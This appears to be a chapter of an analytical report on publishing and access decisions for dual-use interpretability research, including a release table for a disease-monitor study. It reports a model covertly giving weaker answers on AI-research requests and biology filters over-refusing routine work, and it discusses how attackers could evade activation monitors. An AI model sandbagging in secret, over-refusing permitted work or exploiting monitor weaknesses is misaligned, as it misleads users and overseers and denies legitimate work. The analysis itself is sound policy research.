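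### Checking users before unlocking knowledge

A related proposal is to control a model's answers instead of files. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, argues that the same question can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. The conversation alone isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, because a user can make up a reassuring story. Wybitul therefore proposes that the provider of a hosted model verify some facts about the user.

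The provider would work with specialists to divide sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk. Most knowledge would stay open to everyone. A moderate-risk category might require an identity check, which Wybitul says costs less than $2 per user, and a high-risk one might require an existing biosafety certificate. As the model writes, a classifier would check which category the answer falls into. If the user lacks clearance for that category, the system could refuse or, when the classifier is unsure, log the exchange and have someone review it.

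The case for giving verified users access is strongest for answers that a model would otherwise withhold from everyone. A virologist could then get verified and receive an answer instead of a refusal, and if the check is strict enough, this need not reduce safety.

Checks are harder to justify for answers that anyone can already get. Wybitul wants some of these checks because an attacker can split a dangerous question into several that look ordinary. He estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of requests. But the checks would fall unevenly, since a biology student might face one every day and most other people never would.

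Wybitul considers three ways of detecting the category. A provider could train separate models for different groups of users, which would be robust but impractical with dozens of categories. It could add a classifier to an existing model, which is proven technology, but an attacker may be able to fool a classifier that is weaker than the model it monitors. Or it could keep each sensitive subject in its own module, as GRAM later did, and use software to detect when the module becomes active. An attacker who kept the module inactive to avoid detection would also lose the knowledge inside it. Nobody had tested this when Wybitul proposed it, and Roland and colleagues didn't test GRAM's modules for this purpose.

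The proposal can't do everything its title suggests. Wybitul calls it high-level, and no experiment supports it. He acknowledges that linking people's identities to their questions creates a risk of surveillance and leaks, that some countries don't issue the relevant certificates, and that some dangerous knowledge may consist entirely of parts that ordinary science needs. In addition, someone with the training to hold a certificate may still intend harm.

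The main limit of these checks for interpretability is that they work only on a hosted system. Neuronpedia could ask for identification before it lets someone steer a strong model, but nobody can enforce that check once the person has the model and the SAE on their own computer.

### A release table for the disease study

The disease team has its prompts, probes for both models, and an SAE for the small open model, trained on ordinary web text. It has no model answers because it never let either model answer the prompts. Its two reviewers now go through the folder.

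| Artefact | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measles and boiler sentences, marrow questions | Release | They are harmless, and others can use them to test the code |
| Public-health questions, with and without harmful intent | Controlled access, without copies | Each is mild, but the set shows what worries specialists |
| 203 prompts with technical details, and their activations | Withhold, then delete on the agreed date | They contain usable detail, and the scores are enough to check the arithmetic |
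| Probe for the small model | Release | It reveals no prompts, and the model is too weak to help an attacker |
| Probe for the frontier model | Give to the developer only | Outsiders can't run it, so publishing it would help almost nobody |
| Steering direction for contagious disease, small model | Release | Anyone could rebuild it from the measles sentences |
| SAE for the small model | Release unfiltered | Its training text is ordinary, and a filter would protect very little |
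| Feature labels | Release | Anyone with the SAE could regenerate them |
| Text excerpts | Release, except for weapons-related features | The strongest examples could be the most hazardous passages in the data |
| Code | Release with the marrow questions as sample data | It holds no hazardous text once the team has checked it for stray prompts |
| Detection and false-alarm rates | Publish | Readers need them to judge the probe |
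| What the frontier monitor misses | Tell the developer now, and review publication after six months | An attacker could use the details until the developer fixes the problem |

The public-health questions caused the most argument. The team had written them in pairs, one ordinary and one harmful, that differ only in intent. Anyone who read the ordinary questions would therefore know the subject of every harmful one. For this reason the whole file is restricted, although one reviewer wanted to publish the ordinary questions and restrict only the harmful ones.

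The last row records the decision that was postponed at the first review. The paper will report how often the probe fails but won't describe the requests it fails on. The six-month date was included because a developer has an obvious interest in keeping its monitor's weaknesses private permanently. If the developer has fixed the problem by then, the team can publish the details. Otherwise, the reviewers have to decide whether keeping them secret still protects anyone.

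The team can reuse the table when it submits the paper to a conference that asks about safeguards. The team can't answer "not applicable", but two sentences about its access rules would be enough.

The table below uses the formula from the section on estimating risk to show roughly what these decisions achieve. It gives each output's contribution, based on the earlier central figures and three further assumptions: controlled access cuts the chance of an attacker using the public-health questions from 5% to 1%, the technical prompts have a 0.1% chance of leaking to an attacker before deletion, and the developer keeps the details of the monitor's failures private.

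| Output | If the team released everything | Under the release table |
|---|---|---|
| Public-health questions | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Technical prompts | 1% | 0.02% |
| What the monitor misses | 0.5% | 0 |
| Total | 1.55% | 0.03% |
| Added risk per year | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 1.1 million |

The inputs are guesses, so the totals could be badly wrong. Still, the technical prompts account for two-thirds of the estimated remaining risk, even though the team never releases them. If that share is roughly right, deleting the file on time would reduce the risk more than any further restriction on the rest of the folder.

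## The case for openness and the case for restriction

The disease team decided on each file separately, but its reviewers still need a default for cases where the arguments are closely balanced. Interpretability researchers disagree about what it should be. Much of the debate took place in 2022 and 2023 on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites for discussing AI safety. Most of the people involved weren't worried about weapons, so their arguments may not apply to a file of prompts about disease.

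### Two different worries

Some people worry that interpretability research speeds up AI progress in general. Someone who understands why a model works may be able to build a stronger one, and people who expect very capable AI to be dangerous would then have less time to make it safe. In this debate, "capabilities" means what models can do, and "alignment" means getting them to do what people intend.

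The other worry is that a study helps someone build a weapon or mount an attack. This harm comes from an attacker, whereas the first comes from developers doing their ordinary work.

The two problems called "dual use" involve different files. An insight into how transformers copy text could help a developer but would be useless to someone making a weapon. The disease team's 203 technical prompts could help someone make a weapon, but no developer would build a better model from them. A more capable model does eventually give an attacker better help, but that route is slow and indirect compared with leaking the prompts.

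### Has interpretability made models more capable?

The best-known example is H3, a design for language models from December 2022. In an ordinary transformer, each token can use information from every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. In H3, the corresponding computation grows only slightly faster than the length. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post, notes that the H3 researchers drew on Anthropic's study of induction heads, which are components that notice a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. The paper on a second design, Hyena, credits the same study.

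One reader replied that no advance of this kind had contributed to a leading model. That claim is weaker now, because NVIDIA and others have since used layers from Mamba, a design that builds on H3, in large models. It is still unclear how much of this depended on interpretability, because the H3 researchers might have found their design without it.

*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) argues that sustained study of attention has led to many fundamental improvements. Potts counts informal analysis as interpretability, which makes the claim easier to defend but less relevant to whether anyone should withhold a probe. Goodfire's *Intentional design* describes using interpretability to guide training and gives fewer hallucinations as an early example. Improving models is now an explicit aim of some interpretability work, so the first worry is more concrete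 than it was in 2023. But a model that invents fewer facts is also safer in some respects, and nobody seems to have measured how much published interpretability research has sped up AI progress.

### The defender's advantage

Hobbhahn (2022), in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, borrows a distinction from biosecurity. Scientists who make a virus more dangerous to study defences against it are certain to create a threat but may never produce a working vaccine, and even a working vaccine may fail against a slightly altered virus. Vaccines against whole families of viruses, better masks and better ventilation protect against many threats without creating a new one. Hobbhahn thinks interpretability is mostly like this second kind of work, and gives six reasons. He was writing about capabilities, so the second column of the table covers whether each reason also holds for misuse.

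| Hobbhahn's reason | Does it hold for weapons and attacks? |
|---|---|
| Safety researchers can act on a finding at once, while capabilities researchers have more work to do | Only partly. Building a monitor takes work, but a steering direction works immediately on an open model |
| The research needs no new capabilities | Yes for methods, but not for a study that writes hazardous prompts |
| It doesn't require deploying the model | Yes. A team can often save activations without generating answers |
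| Tools developed for one model often help with others | Yes, but attackers benefit as well |
| Fast tools could one day catch dangerous behaviour during training | It has little bearing on misuse, and Hobbhahn is unsure about it anyway |
| Alignment needs interpretability, and capabilities research doesn't | Mostly. Attackers have simpler ways to alter an open model, but evading a monitor is easier for someone who knows how it works |

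The biosecurity comparison supports publishing methods but not hazardous test material. When the disease team writes a technical prompt, it definitely creates a hazard, while the detector it hopes to build may not work. Hobbhahn warns against the same pattern on a much larger scale.

He also allows for exceptions. A very general method more clearly helps defenders than a detailed account of one phenomenon does, and researchers can share a doubtful result with a few people instead of publishing it.

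A reader objected that once a tool is online, defenders should assume the worst adversary has it. The reader meant a superintelligent AI trained on the whole internet, which would know what researchers expected to see and could fake it. The objection is less speculative when the adversary is a person who has read a paper about a company's monitor.

Barez and colleagues suggest that developers combine several independent safeguards and test them against adversaries who know exactly how they work. This is a good approach in principle, because publishing the design of a monitor that passes such a test would do little harm. But activation monitors haven't reached that standard. Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini did worst on attacks that another model had rewritten to avoid detection, so for now the details of what a monitor misses are worth protecting.

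### Weighing safety against capabilities

Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, reject a general rule. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Publishing is good by default, because it lets others build on the work and draws more researchers into the field.
2. Understanding a system better makes it easier to improve, so publishing can also advance capabilities.
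3. The two effects probably grow together. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities so far only because it isn't yet good enough to do much for anyone.
4. The decision should therefore depend on how much a result helps alignment compared with capabilities. Researchers should first show results with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely.

The fourth step is hard to apply because, as Hobbhahn and Chan concede, researchers often can't tell in advance what a result will lead to. Neel Nanda, one of several researchers whose opinions they collected, thinks trying to track indirect effects is mostly paralysing. He would ask whether a result directly helps a capabilities researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models. He also thinks newcomers worry far too much about advancing capabilities by accident, since a first project is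 very unlikely to do so.

Weighing a study's benefits against its risks works better for misuse than for capabilities progress, because the hazards are easier to see. A biosecurity specialist can read a prompt and recognise a detail that shouldn't be there, but nobody could have read the study of induction heads and predicted Mamba. When the concern is capabilities outpacing safety, it makes sense to compare how much a study speeds up each. An attack, however, does the same damage no matter how much good the study did elsewhere, so for misuse a team should subtract the expected harm from the expected benefit rather than just check that the benefit is several times larger.

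Hobbhahn and Chan's warning about track records also applies here. They expect a small number of publishing decisions to have most of the impact, so five harmless releases are little evidence that a sixth, more important one will be safe. In the disease team's case, nearly all the added risk comes from the technical prompts and the details of what the monitor misses. Even years of publishing measles sentences without harm would not show the team whether those two files are safe to release.

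Nanda and Stephen Casper, another contributor, suggest that research too risky to publish is often not worth doing. The advice is sensible for capabilities research, where a researcher can usually pick another topic, but less convincing for weapons detectors, because someone has to test them on realistic requests and shouldn't publish those requests afterwards.

### Sharing within a trusted network

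Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, would go further. *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (Soares, 2023) supports interpretability research but opposes publishing all of it indefinitely. Soares thought the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities, and that secrecy would hinder its growth. But if the field ever understands models well enough to make a real difference to safety, he expects it to find serious capability improvements first, so researchers would have to stop publishing before then. He proposes a network across organisations whose members share freely with one another and promise not to use what they learn to advance capabilities.

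Soares's proposal is milder than its critics sometimes suggest. He admits that secrecy slows research, and says that keeping direct capabilities research private is much more important.

One reader thought Soares still underestimated the harm of restriction because he treated interpretability as a search for a few big insights. The reader argued that it is also a set of tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small things. The reader would accept capabilities arriving six months sooner if, in five years, anyone could easily look inside their own model. Soares had already acknowledged that openness could both speed up AI and improve the odds of a good outcome, but he doubted that it would in practice. Neither offers evidence, and the case for openness may differ between a software library and a theory of how models reason.

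Another reader pointed out that cautious researchers are the most willing to stop publishing, so a voluntary network could leave public research to those who worry less.

Timing may be the weakest part of the plan. A network has to close before researchers reach a dangerous insight, but they may not recognise it as dangerous until someone else has built on it. The H3 researchers cited work that Anthropic had already published, so closing the field afterwards would have made no difference.

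These problems are smaller for weapons-related files. The team knows which file is dangerous as soon as someone writes it, and ten vetted recipients are much less likely to leak it than several hundred. McKernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, compare contained insights to the smallpox samples that a few secure laboratories still hold. They call the analogy imperfect, and it fits a prompt file better than an insight, because people can't lock up an idea they have already explained to colleagues.

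A network for weapons-related files would also need a different membership rule from the one Soares proposes. Soares wants people who promise not to push capabilities, which would exclude many staff at large AI developers. Those developers run the monitors, so their staff most need to know what a monitor misses. The rule could also admit researchers who are careless with files or have no training in handling dangerous biology.

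### The survey's case against restriction

Barez and colleagues accept that interpretability can help attackers, since a method for correcting facts in a model can also insert false ones. They would keep some detailed analyses out of public view. But they argue that better understanding of complex systems has often helped both attackers and defenders, and that openness allows replication, independent scrutiny and the discovery of hidden failures. They conclude that dual use calls for care in deploying and evaluating the research but doesn't justify restricting the research itself.

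The historical premise is weaker than it looks, because attackers and defenders can both gain from a discovery and still gain unequally, as Hobbhahn's example of enhanced viruses shows. The survey doesn't measure which side gains more from interpretability. It makes a stronger argument that if a hidden flaw in a safeguard is more dangerous than a published one, because nobody will fix it, then openness can reduce risk even when attackers read the same papers. That is plausible for a hosted model, whose developer can retrain the monitor within weeks, but less plausible for an open-weight model, since nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded.

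In practice, Soares and the survey by Barez and colleagues are closer than their conclusions suggest. Both would publish most current work and hold something back, but they differ on when to withhold. Soares would do so once the field as a whole becomes powerful, whereas Barez and colleagues would judge each analysis by its potential harm. For misuse the second approach is clearly better, because a harmful prompt file is dangerous even if the rest of the field is immature. But Barez and colleagues don't say who should make the judgement, and a researcher who wants to publish is not the ideal person to make it.

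### What refusals cost biologists

The drawbacks of restriction are easiest to measure in a related practice, in which hosted models refuse to answer questions. The clearest figures come from *BioSecBench-Refusal*, a benchmark by Wintermute and colleagues that mixes routine biology tasks with tasks that conceal a hazard. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks and took each routine one from published research. One routine task calls for small proteins that bind to a snake toxin, as antivenom development does. In the hazardous tasks, the danger is usually in an attached file, so an agent has to analyse a sequence or a structure to find it.

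The researchers ran all 107 tasks three times on each of 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it use files and tools, for a total of 5,136 runs. They counted requests that the provider's filter blocked before the model could reason about them separately from requests that the model declined. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones, and most refusals came from the filters. The filters blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine tasks, and the model declined another 4%.

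LatchBio, which ran the benchmark on its own platform, sells software to biologists and would benefit if models refused less. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, the biotechnology firm that partnered with LatchBio, described his daily experience of using frontier AI for bioengineering as "one of frustration". This interest in fewer refusals is a reason to look closely at the benchmark's design, though it doesn't make the numbers wrong.

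The benchmark's design makes the headline result likely. Many of the routine tasks contain words that sound dangerous, and the specialists wrote the hazardous ones to avoid them. Any filter that reacts to vocabulary will therefore refuse more of the routine tasks than the hazardous ones. The benchmark is good evidence that filters rely on wording, but it provides little evidence of how often an ordinary biologist gets a refusal. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that the routine tasks aren't perfectly safe, and that a developer could reasonably refuse some of them.

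They cite the strong correlation (0.91) between refusal rates on the two sets as further evidence for the wording explanation. But that correlation would also appear if some providers were stricter than others about all biology.

The researchers then asked the agents to judge whether each task was acceptable instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly rejected between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% before. Each combination had 138 runs, so the gain was 2 to 9 runs. But the change also led GPT-5.5 to reject routine tasks, including a third of those that got past the filter in one set-up. Wintermute and colleagues call the benefit of reasoning preliminary, which seems right.

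### How Anthropic narrowed its filter on Claude Fable 5

According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company accepted a drawback of this kind when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. It expected to frustrate legitimate users, but waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

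When the filter flags a request, a less capable model answers instead. Anthropic rewrote the filter's written rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In August it reported that the update had cut these switches by about 85% in testing. People can now ask Fable 5 about laboratory results, symptoms and schoolwork much more freely.

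Professional biologists gained far less. Fable 5 still hands over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic says the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company plans to give vetted researchers access, and its verification programme offers life scientists looser safeguards on some of its other models.

The 85% figure shows that the first filter was much broader than it needed to be, but not that the new one has the right scope. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use requests, but it doesn't give the share of those requests the classifier missed before and after the change. So outsiders can't tell whether the added convenience came with some loss of safety.

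Safeguards in cybersecurity have similar drawbacks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new cyber classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

These figures all concern restrictions on answers, so they can't show what researchers lose when a team withholds a probe or a prompt set. They do show that a developer's first guess at a safe boundary can be far too cautious, and that the developer may correct it within two months if enough people complain, though a withheld dataset has fewer users to complain.

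### Replication and outside scrutiny

Barez and colleagues give a good example of how open research can correct earlier work. In 2023, researchers proposed an account of how small networks learn a type of abstract algebra. In 2024, a second group argued that the account was incomplete and offered another. A year later, a third group showed that both were incomplete and found a broader explanation that covered them. The first explanation was careful work, and it might have stood for much longer if nobody outside the original team had been able to test it.

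Errors of this sort matter more when the research concerns a safeguard. Barez and colleagues warn that a team may search part of a model, find no mechanism for deception, and report that the model has none. They want researchers to state how much of the model they examined. Readers can check such a claim only if they have the model and the methods.

Outsiders can seldom check safety claims about the most capable models. A developer may report that a monitor catches nearly all harmful requests, but outsiders can't run the monitor, see the test prompts or record the model's activations. They have to trust the developer, which has a commercial reason to report good results. Independent testers with access to the system can partly solve this problem if they choose their own tests and can publish unfavourable results.

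Critics of restriction sometimes have to withhold some of their own material. Wintermute and colleagues have published only two of their 107 tasks and restrict access to the rest, for good reason. Readers therefore can't judge whether the other 60 tasks classed as routine are in fact routine, though the main finding depends on it. The algebra researchers didn't have this problem, because nothing in their work was hazardous. Replication is a strong argument for releasing code, methods and harmless test material, but it doesn't require publishing the disease team's technical prompts, since outsiders can submit their own probes for testing.

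### Who gains from restriction

When access to AI research is restricted, the people who keep it mostly work for large companies. Another episode with Fable 5 shows why this causes resentment. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model secretly gave weaker answers to requests about developing frontier AI. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document. It estimated that the limits would affect 0.03% of traffic and said the limits avoided speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

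That share is tiny, but the limits mainly affected AI researchers. Hiding the limits made them worse, because anyone who tested the model's research ability would have measured the weakened version without knowing it. After a day of criticism, Anthropic said, "We made the wrong tradeoff", and promised to make the limits visible.

Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected to the secrecy and also pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering others, so the frontier would still advance and power would become more concentrated. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy would strengthen the argument that companies exaggerate safety concerns to protect a monopoly.

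This objection is powerful against restrictions on general AI research, because a developer's rivals want the research being withheld. It has much less force against withholding a file of weapons-related prompts, which would give a rival no commercial advantage. But a rule meant for such files can expand to cover general research. If a company cites weapons as a reason to deny outsiders all access to activations, it also keeps them from studying unrelated subjects. A fair rule would restrict the hazardous files and the details of current weaknesses, and would also apply to the company's own staff.

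Cautious researchers could also add to the risk by leaving the field. McKernon and Shovelain note that companies have commercial reasons to do interpretability research anyway, and might do it with less care. They suspect this effect is small, because they think commercial researchers already greatly outnumber those motivated by safety.

### Releases can't be recalled

Against all these costs stands the fact that a team can publish a withheld file next year, but can't withdraw a published one. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a dataset would bring one unit of benefit a year for the next ten years, with a 10% chance that it proves dangerous and does H units of harm. Releasing it now is worth

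10 − 0.1H

If the team waits a year, learns whether the dataset is dangerous, and releases it only if it is safe, the value is

0.9 × 9 = 8.1

Waiting is better if H is more than 19, meaning that the harm would outweigh 19 years of the dataset's benefit. If the chance of danger is 1%, H must exceed 109. The harm from a mass-casualty attack would easily exceed both thresholds, so even a small chance that a file could contribute to one can justify a delay.

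The calculation assumes that the team will have an answer by the end of the year. If the team learns nothing, it faces the same choice and has lost a year's benefit. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to wait for a particular event, such as a developer's fix or a test on the next generation of open models, but not to postpone everything indefinitely. Waiting has practically no value for the measles sentences because the chance of danger is practically zero.

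Withholding research can also do permanent harm. If an attack succeeds because nobody outside one company could improve a detector, publishing the research afterwards won't undo the damage. But a team can end the risk from withholding whenever it chooses, by releasing the material.

### What would change minds

Developers could settle much of the argument about capabilities by tracing the main improvements in a flagship model to their sources. Soares's case for closing the field would be much stronger if several came from published interpretability research. Some companies now use interpretability to guide training, but if none of the improvements came from that published research, his concern would look premature.

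For open-weight models, researchers could give two groups the same model and ask them to change its behaviour on a harmless topic it had been trained to avoid. One group would have the published SAEs, probes and feature labels, and the other would have only ordinary retraining tools. If the first group were no faster, there would be little reason to withhold such artefacts. If it were much faster, that would count against the common claim that simpler attacks already make these artefacts irrelevant.

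A developer with a hosted monitor could give a randomly chosen half of its outside testers a description of what the monitor misses. If 10% of the uninformed testers and 20% of the informed ones got past it, the trial would need about 200 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller trial could easily find no clear difference and leave the dispute unresolved, as happened with the laboratory trial of novices. If a large trial found no difference, developers would lose their best reason for keeping such details secret.

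Supporters of restriction should also want to measure how much it hinders research. Data holders could record how many requests they receive, how long they take to answer, and how many errors outsiders find once they have access. Model providers could have independent biologists review a random sample of blocked requests and estimate the working time lost. If most blocked requests were legitimate and the delays lasted weeks, the current filters would be hard to defend. Complaints about over-refusal would be less persuasive if scientists mostly got what they needed from a slightly weaker model.
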